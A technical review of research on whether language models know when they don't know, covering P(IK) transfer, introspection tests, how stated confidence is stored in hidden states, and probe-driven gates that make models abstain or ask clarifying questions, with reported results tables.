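| Filling in a missing word (LAMBADA) | 0.606 | 0.431 | 0.853 | 0.108 |
| Writing Python functions | 0.687 | 0.164 | 0.881 | 0.109 |
| Maths word problems (GSM8K) | 0.624 | 0.200 | 0.752 | 0.121 |

The trivia-trained model's ability to rank questions carried over well to arithmetic, less well to Python and word problems, and hardly at all to missing words. The values of its estimates carried over less well than the ranking. On arithmetic, it ranked questions very well but had a much higher Brier score than a model trained on arithmetic. On missing words, it gave low estimates for every question and did worse than a constant estimate of 50%. A threshold chosen on trivia would have failed on both tasks, as the original cut-offs did for Lavi and colleagues' directions.

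Training on four kinds of task instead of one improved the ranking on GSM8K, which was new to both versions, but it also made a mostly underconfident model overconfident.

P(IK) also changed sensibly in response to material absent from its training. When asked which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013, the 52-billion-parameter model estimated an 18% chance that it would answer correctly. Adding a Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame to the prompt raised the estimate to 78%. On word problems, good hints raised the estimate more than bad ones, and hints for other problems lowered it. Merely having learned which trivia topics are hard would not produce these changes, though an outside reader could also see that the article contains the answer.

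### Predicting oneself and predicting another model

Kadavath and colleagues recognised that P(IK) might measure only how hard a question is in general. To test this, they compared two 12-billion-parameter models with the same design but different pretraining data. On trivia, only the first model answered 650 of the questions correctly, and only the second answered another 826 correctly. The first model's average P(IK) was 46% on the questions that only it got right and 41% on those that only the second got right. The second model's averages were 48% on its own set and 41% on the first model's. P(IK) therefore depended slightly on what the particular model knew, as well as on general difficulty.

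In a second test, they trained each model to predict its own successes and the other's, giving both the same record of right and wrong answers. The second model predicted its own successes with an AUROC of 0.872, and the first model predicted them with 0.846. For the first model's successes, the two tied at 0.863. On average, a model's AUROC for predicting its own successes was only 0.013 higher than the other model's. The two models often succeeded and failed on the same questions, which limits how large this advantage could be, but the results were similar on the questions that only one of them got right.

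*Looking Inward* (2024) argues that models can learn about themselves by introspection. It compares how well a model predicts its own behaviour with how well a second model, trained on that behaviour, predicts it. If the first model predicts better, it may be using information that the record of its behaviour doesn't contain.

*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) objects that the two models may also differ in training data or built-in tendencies, which could produce the gap without any introspection. Testing both models in both roles, as Kadavath and colleagues did, rules out that one is better at predicting in general, but not that a model's training data makes it good at predicting any model with similar training. Testing for that would require a near twin, trained on the same data from a different random start. If the twin predicted the model as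 well as the model predicted itself, the advantage would come from what they have in common. The same paper also examines whether introspection can appear in models not trained to predict their own outputs.

Comparing two answers to the same question also controls for difficulty, because an observer who knows only how hard the question is must score both the same. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) applied this control to hidden states from early in the working, before any answer appears. Across different questions, the hidden states added little to a prediction that already used the question's difficulty. But they separated right from wrong attempts at the same question, so some of the signal is specific to the attempt. A probe read this signal from the hidden states, which doesn't show that the model could report it.

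A model's report of its confidence can also be useful without privileged access to its internal state. In an experiment with DeepSeek, writing out long working before answering made the model's stated confidence much more informative, even on simple factual questions that don't normally need any working. But a second model that saw only the working arrived at very similar confidences, so DeepSeek may have just summarised the alternatives it had written down. The source of the confidence may not matter to a user who wants a warning about wrong answers, but it determines whether the report reflects an unspoken signal.

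### Noticing a change in the hidden states

Researchers can change a model's hidden states without changing the text, so that the model cannot infer the change from the text. In 2025, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic published experiments that placed a known concept in a Claude model's hidden states and asked whether the model noticed. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, cite this work as evidence of some introspective awareness, but leave open whether models introspect in any stronger sense.

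Models can notice a disturbance in their activations more easily than they can identify it. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) cites work by Fornasiere and colleagues in which models recognise random noise applied to their activations, and a paper by Lederman and Mahowald that calls such introspection "content-agnostic". If models mainly notice that something is unusual, and not what it is, this ability would not let them read a confidence signal. That signal also varies naturally from one question to the next, so there is no disturbance to notice.

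Lindsey also tested whether models can control their hidden states. The model had to copy a sentence while either thinking about an unrelated word or not thinking about it. The word was more strongly present in the hidden states when the model was told to think about it. Others replicated the test informally and found the same effect in 14 open models, ranging from about 0.3 billion to 235 billion parameters, with no clear trend with size. They doubt that metacognition explains the effect, since even such tiny models show it. They suspect a simpler mechanism, in which the instruction marks the sentence as something to attend to.

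In *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2025) adapted neurofeedback, a neuroscience method in which people learn to influence their own brain activity by watching a measurement of it. For a language model, examples in the prompt take the place of the measurement. The model must then report or change its activity along a chosen direction in its hidden states. Success depended on the number of examples, how much of the natural variation in the model's activity lay along the direction, and whether the direction had a recognisable meaning. Li and colleagues conclude that models can monitor only a small part of their own activity.

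The role of meaning also invites the objection that, if activity along a direction follows an obvious topic in the text, a model can learn to report it by reading the text, as an observer could. The result still matters for uncertainty because, if a model can report only some directions, a probe could find a confidence signal in one of the others that the model has no way to express.

### How a stated confidence comes about

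Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues studied what happens inside a model when it states its confidence. Their main model, Google's Gemma 3 27B, answered trivia questions and then rated its confidence in categories such as "Almost certain". The ratings separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.71.

The model could evaluate its answer when asked for a rating, or it could do so as it finishes the answer and store the result. To distinguish these possibilities, the researchers examined the model's hidden state at the line break right after the answer. A language model can't look ahead, so at this token it has no information that anyone will ask for a rating. If the hidden state already contains a confidence estimate that later affects the rating, the model must have computed it without being asked.

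The experiments support the idea that the model stores its confidence at the line break before giving a rating. Steering there raised or lowered the later rating, most effectively in layers 21 to 25, but the same steering one token later had no effect. The researchers also replaced the hidden state at the line break after a high-confidence answer with one from a low-confidence answer to another question. The rating fell, although the question and answer stayed the same. Swaps between answers of similar confidence had much less effect, so the state carries information about confidence as well as about the particular answer.

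Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues then blocked the final token before the rating from attending to other tokens. With a short prompt that asked for a number from 0 to 9, blocking attention to the question and answer changed about 10% of ratings, no more than blocking attention to an irrelevant token. Blocking attention to the line break changed up to 21%. With a longer prompt, blocking attention to the line break had no effect, perhaps because the information travelled through the hundred or more tokens in between. The researchers consider storage the main route but not the only one.

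The stored confidence reflects more than how probable the answer's tokens were. Six measures of token probability together explained 10% of the variation in the ratings, whereas the hidden state at the line break explained 38% (about 75% in another of the paper's analyses). The researchers call this a richer evaluation of the answer, but the rating predicted correctness slightly less well than the average token probability, which had an AUROC of 0.75.

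These results also suggest that the model judges the finished answer against its own knowledge, much as in P(True), rather than reporting how hard the answer was to find. The researchers pasted each answer back into a new prompt, because a model's hidden states depend only on the tokens so far and are the same whether the model is writing the answer or reading it. The stored confidence would therefore be identical if a person had written that answer. Changing the hidden state just before the answer, where the model picks its first word, also had no effect on the rating.

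Multiple-choice questions seem to work differently, perhaps because the options are already there to evaluate. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, whose equations describe when a model abstains, found that the hidden state just before the answer explained 39% of the variation in Gemma's stated confidence and 58% of the variation in a confidence calculated from its token probabilities. The hidden state at the end of the question, before the options, explained almost none of either. The two predictions were largely independent, so the model held two different signals that could be called confidence, and neither necessarily measures correctness. Kumaran (2026) argues in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* that the confidence models state reflects how committed they are to an answer.

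*Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (Miao and Ungar, 2026) compared stated confidence with correctness in three families of open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. In the base version of Qwen2.5 7B, one probe explained 55% of the variation in how often the model got a question right, and another explained 85% of the variation in the confidence it stated. The weights of the two probes were almost at right angles, with a cosine similarity below 0.04 in every layer. Miao and Ungar conclude that models have the information they need to state their confidence honestly but fail to use it.

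The angle is weak support for this because, as with Du and Hu's directions, near-right angles are the default. Miao and Ungar's second measure, which uses differences between average hidden states instead of probe weights, gives a less clear result. The similarity reached 0.26 for a model that only rated its confidence, which suggests that the rating partly follows correctness. It fell as low as −0.63 when the model solved the problem and rated itself in the same reply, which Miao and Ungar call reasoning contamination. The negative similarity is a reason to ask for the rating separately, though it doesn't by itself mean that the model states higher confidence when it is wrong.

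They also showed that stated confidence is easy to change. Steering moved Llama 3.1 8B's average confidence on trivia from 48% down to 18% or up to 88%. They found the steering direction by asking the same question under 11 prompts that encouraged more or less confidence and comparing the hidden states. Because the question stays the same, its difficulty can't affect the difference. The direction therefore captures how sure the model sounds, and one wouldn't expect it to track whether the answers are correct.

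Their remedy is to read the probability of a right answer from the probe and steer the model's stated confidence to match. They report that this improves calibration four- to sevenfold. This shows that the signal exists and that the stated confidence can express it, but because an outside program connects the two, it doesn't show that the model can do so by itself.

*Knowing Before Speaking* (Kim, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, also looked for a signal before the answer begins, as Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues did. The spread of Qwen2.5 7B's probability over possible first tokens predicted wrong trivia answers with an AUROC of 0.80. A system that used this spread and a second, weaker signal to decide when to abstain declined 29 of 200 questions. The model would have got 20 of those wrong, and the system missed 52 other errors.

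Kim's causal evidence is less convincing. For 20 pairs of questions, such as the capitals of France and Burkina Faso, Kim gradually replaced a hidden state from the question the model couldn't answer with one from the question it could. The average spread fell steadily, but the spread fell in only 65% of the pairs, which could be chance (p = 0.165). After full replacement, the average equalled that of the known questions, as one would expect if the model had simply begun to answer "Paris". Despite the paper's title, Kim never asks the model to state its confidence, so the paper can't show whether this early signal affects the confidence the model reports.

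### What a poor report can mean

Stated confidence is often uninformative. *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (2023) found that models of the time mostly gave multiples of 5 between 80% and 100%, whatever the question, and suggested that they were imitating how people talk. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes cases where stated confidence was near chance while probes on the same questions reached AUROCs of 0.6 to 0.8, and calls this a readout failure. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) cites evidence that even heavy prompt engineering doesn't close the gap between how sure language models sound and their internal confidence.

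Researchers have to check their measurements before concluding that a model reports its uncertainty poorly. Cacioli first reported that the stated confidence of GPT-oss-120B, an open OpenAI model, barely separated right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.530. But Cacioli's program had entered a confidence of 50 whenever it found no number in the reply, which happened for 980 of 1,500 questions. On the 518 replies that remained after the correction, the AUROC was 0.800.

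Asking models about their "confidence" in particular may be part of the problem. In Bhattacharyya and colleagues' study, the best of a model's other self-ratings, usually effort or ability, predicted failure better than confidence did, improving AUROC by 0.07 to 0.10 on average. Effort ratings are also self-reports, so these models' self-reports must contain some information about likely failure that their stated confidence leaves out. An observer could also estimate from the task how much effort it takes, so this information need not be private to the model.

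A model's stated confidence can become a better guide to whether its answers are correct without the model getting better at monitoring its own uncertainty. Cacioli compared successive models on questions that the older one had got wrong with a stated confidence of at least 70. From Gemma 3 27B to Gemma 4 31B, the AUROC of stated confidence rose from 0.565 to 0.771. The newer model answered 83% of those questions correctly, but was almost as confident as the older one on the rest. Most of the improvement came from removing confident errors. From Claude Opus 4.1 to 4.5, the AUROC rose from 0.708 to 0.798, but the newer model correctly answered only 35% of the questions that the older one had confidently got wrong. On those it still got wrong, average confidence fell from 89 to 81, which looks more like an improvement in monitoring.

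If the measurement is sound, a model's poor report of its uncertainty has three possible explanations. The model may have no signal about whether its answer is correct. It may have a signal that can't influence its report. Or the signal may influence the report, but the usual rating expresses it badly, for example because every rating falls between 90 and 100.

An experiment could test whether a probe detects something specific to a model by collecting one right and one wrong answer from the model to each of many questions. The probe, trained on other questions, would try to pick the right answer in each pair. A very similar model would do the same after reading only the question and the two answers. If the probe does no better than the similar model, it has found nothing specific to the original model.

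If the probe does better, the researcher would swap the hidden state's component along the probe's direction between the two answers. Unlike most steering, this keeps the component within its natural range. The model would then report its confidence as a number, in words, as a rating of effort, and by choosing the more reliable of two answers. Swapping components along random directions would show how much any such change disturbs the reports.

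| Explanation | Probe beats the near twin | Exchanging the signal changes some report | Usual rating tracks correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| No signal specific to the model | No | Not tested | No better than the twin |
| Signal present but unavailable to speech | Yes | No | No better than the twin |
| Signal available but misreported | Yes | Yes | Poorly |

A negative result in the middle column would need checking, because the exchange along the probe's direction may miss other copies of the signal. One check is to swap the whole hidden state at the line break, as Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues did. If the full swap changes the report but the exchange doesn't, the report relies on something other than the signal the probe detects.

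For Gemma 3 27B, the full swap changed the report, so some confidence signal can reach the report in that model. For the models whose stated confidence is near chance, a probe that scores 0.6 to 0.8 is relevant only to the first column. Without the swap, "readout failure" could mean either that the signal can't reach the report or that the report expresses it badly. A new scale or a different question might fix bad expression, but a signal that can't reach the report would require a change to the model or an outside program that reads the probe.

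## Letting a probe decide when to abstain or ask

If a signal of not knowing doesn't affect a model's reply, an outside program called a gate can act on the signal instead. The gate compares a probe's output with a threshold and overrides the model's choice when the output crosses it. A gate could be a product feature, and it is also an experiment on the model's decision.

A gate can override the model in three ways. It can discard the answer and print a fixed abstention instead. It can insert an instruction, such as to ask the user a question, and let the model write the rest, as Liu and colleagues did for reasoning models and Wagner did for premise checks. Or it can steer the hidden states towards abstention. All three can deprive the user of some correct answers.

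### Replacing the answer

Luo, He and colleagues (2026), in *You Only Pass Once*, built a gate that discards the model's answer and abstains when a question's score suggests that the passage lacks the answer. The score comes from the same kind of direction that Lavi and colleagues used. They compared the gate with training the same judgement into the model, either through a small add-on network that edits the hidden states or through small changes to the model's weights. The table shows how often each method correctly judged whether a passage was sufficient, averaged over four datasets with Qwen2.5 7B.

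| Method | Same dataset | Other datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed direction | 82.5% | 80.2% |
| Trained add-on network | 84.2% | 67.8% |
| Trained weight changes | 91.2% | 68.9% |

Asking the model whether the passage was sufficient gave 71.3%. On unfamiliar datasets, both trained versions did worse than that, and the direction did better.

The test's design helped the direction's threshold carry over to new datasets. Luo and colleagues set the threshold at each new dataset's median score, which flags half of the questions, and exactly half of the questions were unanswerable. The gate therefore wrongly flags about as many answerable questions as it misses unanswerable ones, so at 80.2% accuracy, it would block about 20% of the answerable questions. If only one question in ten were unanswerable, the median would still flag half of all questions, including at least 44% of the answerable ones.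 A developer who doesn't know how common unanswerable questions are would need another way to set the threshold.

The full system also has a network trained to improve the model's answers. With the 7B model, the full system raised the share of correct answers and abstentions from 62.2% to 84.9% on RepLiQA, but only from 82.6% to 83.5% on SQuAD 2.0. Some of the gain comes from better answers rather than from the gate. The training also made the models less likely to abstain unprompted, so the gate had to replace abstentions that the original model would have made.

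### Choosing how often to answer

A gate can also target correctness. *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses hidden states to score how uncertain an answer is, and sets the threshold for abstaining using a method with statistical guarantees.

Each layer of a language model moves information between tokens, then passes each token through a small network called an MLP, where researchers think much of the model's factual knowledge is stored. Xu and colleagues measure how much the MLP contributes to the hidden state and how much the state's direction changes from one step to the next. They also measure how close the state is to the average states for earlier right and wrong answers. A trained classifier combines these measurements with the probabilities of the answer's tokens.

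To set the threshold, they take n questions with known answers and choose the share s that the system should answer. The threshold is the uncertainty score that lets the system answer that share. For a new question drawn in the same way, the chance that the system answers it is at least s and less than s + 1/(n + 1).

A second formula concerns the answers that the system gives. If the model got c of the n questions right, and r of those right answers passed the threshold, then the share of given answers that are right should be at least

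[r/(c + 1)] / [s + 1/(n + 1)] × c/n.

Suppose the model gets 400 of 1,000 questions right, the developer sets s to 0.3, and 240 of the right answers pass the gate. The formula gives 0.795, so roughly four in five of the answers given should be right. The gate withholds the other 160 right answers, which is 40% of the model's right answers. This second guarantee is less strict than the first because the formula treats c/n, an estimate from one sample, as the model's true accuracy.

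On average across six datasets, 75% of the answers given were right. For Gemma 3 4B, the score separated right from wrong answers with AUROCs of 0.71 to 0.86, compared with 0.53 to 0.71 for a measure based only on token probabilities. The two were nearly equal on common-sense questions, at 0.72 and 0.71. Some of the score's advantage may come from training on labelled answers, which the simpler measure did not have. Like Wagner's certificates, these guarantees no longer hold when new questions differ in kind from those used to set the threshold.

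### Steering only when a signal is present

Applying the same steering to every question is a poor way to decide when a model should abstain. At full strength, Lavi and colleagues' direction made models abstain on nearly all questions, answerable or not. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa, 2026) found a similar problem with more carefully matched prompts. The study used 64 pairs of prompts for each of three reasons to abstain: ambiguity, a fictional subject and harmfulness. In one pair, the clear question asks when the 2006 film *Casino Royale* came out, and the ambiguous one leaves out the year.

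In Qwen3 4B, adding any of the three directions in the middle layers could make the model abstain more often on prompts it should answer. Each direction also affected abstention for the other two reasons, while random directions had no effect. A developer who steers a model to admit ignorance of made-up novels may therefore also make it refuse harmless requests.

Hasanov, Renzulli and colleagues (2026), in *Dr. No*, tried to reduce this problem by steering more strongly when a model already shows signs of abstaining. They used sparse autoencoders to find three features that are more active when the model rightly abstains and three that are more active when it rightly answers. They then added the first three and subtracted the others, in proportion to how active the abstention features already were. They tested the method with Qwen3.5 2B on maths problems and with an older model, LLaVA 1.6,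 on questions about pictures.

| Method | Maths: right on answerable | Maths: abstained on unanswerable | Pictures: right on answerable | Pictures: abstained on unanswerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered model | 71.3% | 71.0% | 37.5% | 33.2% |
| Prompt to abstain | 67.5% | 82.4% | 6.1% | 93.8% |
| Threshold on output uncertainty | 68.0% | 86.0% | 29.0% | 49.8% |
| Gated steering | 69.2% | 88.2% | 31.5% | 50.3% |

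On maths, gated steering lowered accuracy on answerable problems by about 2 points and raised abstention on unanswerable ones by 17 points. On pictures, it lost about a sixth of the right answers. A threshold on the spread of the model's output probabilities, which needs no access to hidden states, did nearly as well on both tests. Gated steering did not improve results on MuSiQue's multi-step questions.

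Hasanov and colleagues read and push the same features, but the best direction for reading a property need not be the best one for changing it. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested a range of directions proportional to

(Σ + λI)⁻¹ Δμ.

Δμ is the difference between the average hidden states for the two classes, Σ describes how examples vary within each class, and I is the identity matrix. When λ is small, the formula gives less weight to directions in which examples of the same class differ a lot, which helps a detector. When λ is very large, the result is the plain difference between averages. To compare steering fairly, they pushed along each direction until the push changed the model's predictions on unrelated text by the same amount.

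For truthfulness and sentiment, the best direction for steering was closer to the plain difference than the best direction for detection was, in 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and property. The two were less clearly separated for a direction towards "unknown", the one that matters for abstention.

They then used that direction on trivia questions, after sampling each model's answer to every question several times. Steering raised abstention by 18 to 44 percentage points on errors where the wrong answer kept changing, but by only 2 to 5 points on errors that the model repeated at least four times out of five. Orgad and colleagues' probes also did poorly at detecting repeated wrong answers. When Sadeghi and Becker steered only the questions that a probe had flagged, they protected right answers, but only one of three models, Qwen3.5 9B, met both of their conditions. These were to keep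 at least 80% of the extra abstention on changeable errors and to halve the unwanted abstention on questions the model got right.

### How far one probe carries

A gate needs a probe that works on questions unlike those it was trained on. Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Knowing When Not to Answer* more thoroughly than earlier studies had, using six open models of 8 to 31 billion parameters and six datasets. Two datasets contain maths problems with missing information, two contain questions about passages that lack the answer, and two contain questions that nobody can answer. The researchers trained each probe on one dataset, then applied it unchanged, or "frozen", to the others.

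Frozen probes transferred well between datasets whose questions are unanswerable for the same reason. Across all six models and both directions of transfer, AUROCs ranged from 0.77 to 0.97 between the two maths sets and from 0.77 to 0.90 between the two sets of passages.

The results between different reasons depended heavily on the model and the layer. At one choice of layer, the scores between maths and SQuAD 2.0 ranged from 0.38, which is worse than guessing, to 0.94.

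Probes trained on SelfAware, one of the two sets of questions that nobody can answer, scored only 0.46 to 0.57 on the SUM maths problems. Models may represent the two kinds of not-knowing separately, or the probes may have learned SelfAware's wording, which Wagner also tested. A classifier given only the questions' words scored 0.94 on both SelfAware and KUQ, the other set of unanswerable questions. After Kamiński and colleagues removed the part of the hidden states that those words predict, probes trained on SelfAware scored above 0.65 on SUM in three of the six models, but they leave open which explanation is right.

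### From single questions to conversations

People often give the details of a task over several messages, so a useful gate has to recognise when a conversation contains enough information. Kamiński and colleagues built 423 conversations in which a user reveals one fact per turn. The tasks are maths problems, small Python functions and sentences that must include given facts. Each turn has a label for whether the user has given all the facts needed for an answer. In about a fifth of the conversations, the user does so before the last turn, so the number of turns alone doesn't determine the label.

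Frozen probes trained on single questions failed in conversations. In the middle and late layers, where they work best on single questions, they scored between 0.20 and 0.55 for three of the four models tested. A gate that used them would have stopped asking too early in 74–98% of conversations, by an average of one to two turns.

Probes trained on the conversations themselves scored 0.925 to 0.935. But later turns are more likely to contain enough information, so a probe could do well by detecting how far a conversation has gone. When Kamiński and colleagues compared only conversations at the same turn, the average score fell to between 0.79 and 0.81. A classifier given only the user's words, with no language model, scored 0.79. The hidden states contain the information, but a developer could get about the same signal from the text.

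### A simulated user and four gates

Kamiński and colleagues then used the conversation probes to control when a model asks a question. If a probe estimated at least a 0.5 probability that something was missing, they added a fixed instruction to ask one clarifying question about the most important missing fact. Otherwise the model answered. No probe was trained on the conversation it scored.

Another language model played part of the user's role. It chose which unrevealed fact would answer the question, and a program sent that fact word for word. If none would, the program replied that there were no further details. If the question was vague, the program sent the next fact in the script. This kept the simulated user from giving away anything extra. A person who checked 60 exchanges judged 56 correct and found no leaks.

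One task asks how much money Maria raises by selling muffins. After the first message, which gives only the number of trays, the probe estimates a 0.995 probability that information is missing, and Qwen3.5 9B asks how many muffins each tray holds. On the next turn, the probe triggers another question, and the model asks for the price. The probability then drops to 0.345, although the user hasn't yet said that Maria is donating a quarter of the muffins. The model answers $144, then corrects this to $108 after the user mentions the donation without being asked.

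The researchers compared the probe with three other triggers for the same instruction. An oracle gate uses the true labels to trigger it only while a needed fact is missing. A random gate triggers it as often as the probe gate but at random times. A position gate keeps triggering it until the user has revealed every fact in the script, needed or not, so it would not work outside the experiment. They also tried two methods without a gate: a prompt to ask when unsure, and a recap, before the final answer, of everything the user has said. The table gives the share of conversations that ended with a correct result.

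| | Qwen3.5 9B | Granite 4.1 8B | Gemma 4 12B | Ministral 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided model | 0.764 | 0.598 | 0.506 | 0.811 |
| Probe gate | 0.693 | 0.681 | 0.584 | 0.853 |
| Oracle gate | 0.721 | 0.681 | 0.660 | 0.861 |
| Random gate | 0.510 | 0.537 | 0.300 | 0.584 |
| Position gate | 0.820 | 0.719 | 0.754 | 0.915 |
| Prompt to ask when unsure | 0.759 | 0.811 | 0.459 | 0.766 |
| Recap before the answer | 0.837 | 0.825 | 0.631 | 0.856 |

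### Dividing up the shortfall

The table lets us measure faults in detection separately from faults in the decision. The oracle gate and the probe gate trigger the same instruction and differ only in when they trigger it, so the difference between their scores shows how much imperfect detection lowers the score. The difference between the probe gate's score and the unaided model's score is the gain from overriding the model's decision using the probe's detection.

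| | Qwen3.5 9B | Granite 4.1 8B | Gemma 4 12B | Ministral 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of imperfect detection (oracle − probe) | 0.028 | 0.000 | 0.076 | 0.008 |
| Gain from overriding the decision (probe − unaided) | −0.071 | +0.083 | +0.078 | +0.042 |

The override gained 0.078 for Gemma, and perfect detection would have added about as much again. Granite gained a similar amount, but perfect detection would have added nothing more. Ministral's gain was too small to distinguish from chance. Qwen did worse with the gate than without it.

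Across the four models, the probe missed 10–32% of the turns on which a needed fact was absent. These misses did little harm because the models usually corrected themselves, as Qwen did with the muffins. Conversations with a premature answer ended correctly about as often as those without one.

This recovery depends on the user revealing the remaining facts whether or not the model asks, so a question mostly changes when a fact arrives. Someone who accepted $144 and left would have had the wrong figure. The experiment may therefore understate both the value of asking and the harm of poor detection.

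It also helps explain why a more principled threshold failed. Kamiński and colleagues set the cost of asking at 0.1, plus another 0.7 if nothing was missing. If a model answers complete questions correctly with probability a, their formula says to ask when the probability of missing information exceeds

(a − 0.2)/(a + 0.7).

For a model with a = 0.6, the threshold is 0.31. The formula is derived by assigning a penalty of 1 to both wrong and premature answers, although premature answers did almost no harm in these conversations. With this threshold, Gemma's success fell from 0.584 to 0.407, and the other three models' success changed little.

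### When perfect detection does not help

Qwen scored 0.721 with an oracle gate, below the 0.764 it scored unaided, so poor detection can't explain the loss. Kamiński and colleagues attribute it to how the model uses clarifications. This is a third problem, separate from detecting that something is missing and deciding to ask. A model can ask about the wrong thing, or fail to combine the reply with what it already has.

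Some evidence suggests that Qwen chose its questions poorly. In 71% of its conversations with the probe gate, it asked at least one question that none of the remaining facts could answer. But the figure was 62–77% across the four models, including the two that clearly gained from the gate, so poor questions alone don't explain why Qwen did worse with it.

The position gate complicates the explanation further because it raised Qwen's score to 0.820, so Qwen can benefit from asking if it asks for long enough. The gate also beat the oracle in the other three models. Delaying the answer until everything is known may help a model that would otherwise stick to an early attempt. Alternatively, the oracle's labels may be slightly wrong. After a check found facts wrongly marked as needed, the researchers let an automatic repair shorten the lists of needed facts but never lengthen them. If the repair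 removed a useful fact, the oracle would stop asking too soon.

The timing of questions matters. At the same rate of asking, the probe gate beat the random gate by 0.14 to 0.28, and every model did worse with the random gate than with no gate. The recap, which gathers the facts in one place without detecting whether any are missing, clearly beat the probe gate for Qwen and Granite.

A real user may also be unable to answer. When Kamiński and colleagues used a scripted user who ignored the model's questions, the probe gate scored 0.596 for Qwen and 0.492 for Granite, compared with 0.759 and 0.589 without a gate.

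### One line of prompting beats the gate

On single questions, the gate replaces the answer with a fixed abstention. Kamiński and colleagues gave four models 2,368 questions, half of them unanswerable, and judged each kind of question with a probe trained on the other kinds. The table gives the share of questions on which each model answered correctly or rightly abstained.

| | Qwen3.5 9B | Granite 4.1 8B | Gemma 4 12B | Ministral 3 8B |
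|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided model | 0.378 | 0.378 | 0.427 | 0.315 |
| Probe gate | 0.589 | 0.525 | 0.609 | 0.515 |
| One-line prompt to abstain | 0.636 | 0.611 | 0.663 | 0.582 |

The gate beat the unaided model in every case, but the prompt beat the gate. The gate also abstained on most of the answerable questions. For Qwen, it abstained on 64% of them and 86% of the unanswerable ones. For Granite, the figures were 59% and 73%.

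The threshold caused most of the trouble. For these two models, the gate fired on 94–99% of maths problems, answerable or not, and on none of the SQuAD 2.0 questions. Within each dataset, the probe still usually ranked unanswerable questions above answerable ones. The ranking transferred to a new dataset better than the threshold did, as in Lavi and colleagues' tests. Raising the threshold to 0.9 reduced Qwen's abstention on answerable questions to 47.5%, but its overall score was only 0.603.

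### What a working gate proves

When a gate improves results, the unaided model was making worse choices than the available information allowed. This is evidence of a fault in the model's decisions or in its instructions for making them, but it doesn't establish that the model had the right signal and ignored it.

A probe can take its information from the text that the hidden states encode. In Kamiński and colleagues' conversations, a classifier that saw only the user's words detected missing facts about as well as the probe did. A gate driven by that classifier might have produced the same gains without revealing what the model knew, but the researchers did not test one. They also did no steering, so their results can't show whether the models use the direction that the probe reads.

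The gate also adds a threshold that somebody chose and an instruction to ask or abstain, both of which the unaided model lacks. When Granite was prompted to ask when unsure, and so decided for itself when to ask, it scored 0.811, well above the 0.681 of a gate with perfect labels. Granite's poor unaided result is therefore weak evidence about its ability to decide when to ask, because much of the problem disappeared once it had permission. The same prompt lowered Gemma's score from 0.506 to 0.459, so permission does not help every model.

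A gate's failure to improve results doesn't show that the model's own decision was sound. With Qwen's gate, 88% of questions came on turns where a needed fact was missing, but the final results still got worse. To test the decision itself, a researcher would have to score the choice to ask separately from what the model does with the reply.

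## What fails on new tasks after training

Developers can train a model to abstain, state its confidence or ask for help, instead of using an external gate to override its choices. Such training might sharpen the signal of not knowing, change the threshold at which the model acts on that signal, or only teach a habit tied to the wording of the training questions. Any of these would raise scores on similar questions, so telling them apart requires testing the model on a new task.

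A common method, used in *Purging the Gray Zone* (2026), sorts questions into those the model knows and those it doesn't, then trains the model to imitate the right answer for the first group and "I don't know" for the second. Moon cites R-Tuning (2023) as early work that taught models to decline questions beyond their knowledge, and a 2024 paper by Kapoor and colleagues as work that taught models to state calibrated confidence. A model can learn to imitate these responses without using an internal signal of not knowing, because it could instead learn which topics usually go with "I don't know".

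### Predicting accuracy on unseen topics

Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, tested how far a trained signal generalizes, using ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters and five multiple-choice datasets. Two datasets were versions of MMLU-Pro, a broad test of academic subjects, with 4 or 10 options. One contained medical questions, and two contained arithmetic problems generated by the researchers. They kept whole topics out of training. For example, models trained on MMLU-Pro were tested on computer science, history and philosophy, and models trained on arithmetic were tested on easy multiplication.

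Before answering, each model predicted the probability it would give to the correct option. As Kadavath and colleagues had done for P(IK), the researchers added an extra output for this estimate and trained it together with small changes to the model's weights. The trained copies could no longer answer questions, so the study measures only detection.

Before training, the models' stated confidence on the unseen topics barely correlated with their accuracy (0.04). After training, the correlation averaged 0.73, and it rose for every model on every dataset. Some of this rise may come from the change in measurement, because the first figure uses the models' written percentages and the second uses the extra output. The chat models also received the questions as raw text, without their usual formatting, which may have made their written percentages worse. A linear probe on the unaltered models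 would have shown how much of the signal existed before training.

Yax and colleagues then asked what the trained estimate was following. One candidate was accuracy. Another was output consistency, which measures how strongly a model concentrates its probability on one option, right or wrong:

consistency = 1 − H / log M.

M is the number of options, and H is the entropy of the model's probabilities, which measures how spread out they are. Suppose a model gives one of four options a probability of 0.97 and each of the others 0.01. Its consistency is 0.88 whichever option is correct, but its accuracy is 0.97 if the favoured option is right and 0.01 if it is wrong. The two measures therefore differ most when a model reliably picks the same wrong answer.

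On the unseen medical topics, Qwen3.5 9B's trained estimate correlated more strongly with consistency (0.94) than with accuracy (0.81). It was far too high on many questions where the model reliably chose a wrong option, and it never fell below 25%, the chance level. On easy multiplication, the estimate correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84). The table shows the average difference across all ten models, with positive numbers meaning that the estimate followed accuracy more closely.

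| Trained on | Tested on | Correlation with accuracy minus correlation with consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Sums | Sums | +0.23 |
| Sums | MMLU-Pro and medicine | −0.14 |
| MMLU-Pro or medicine | All five datasets | −0.13 |

The results differed more between kinds of question than between models. Estimates tracked accuracy on questions close to the training data but tracked consistency on more distant ones. The researchers measured distance with a separate model that places texts of similar meaning near each other.

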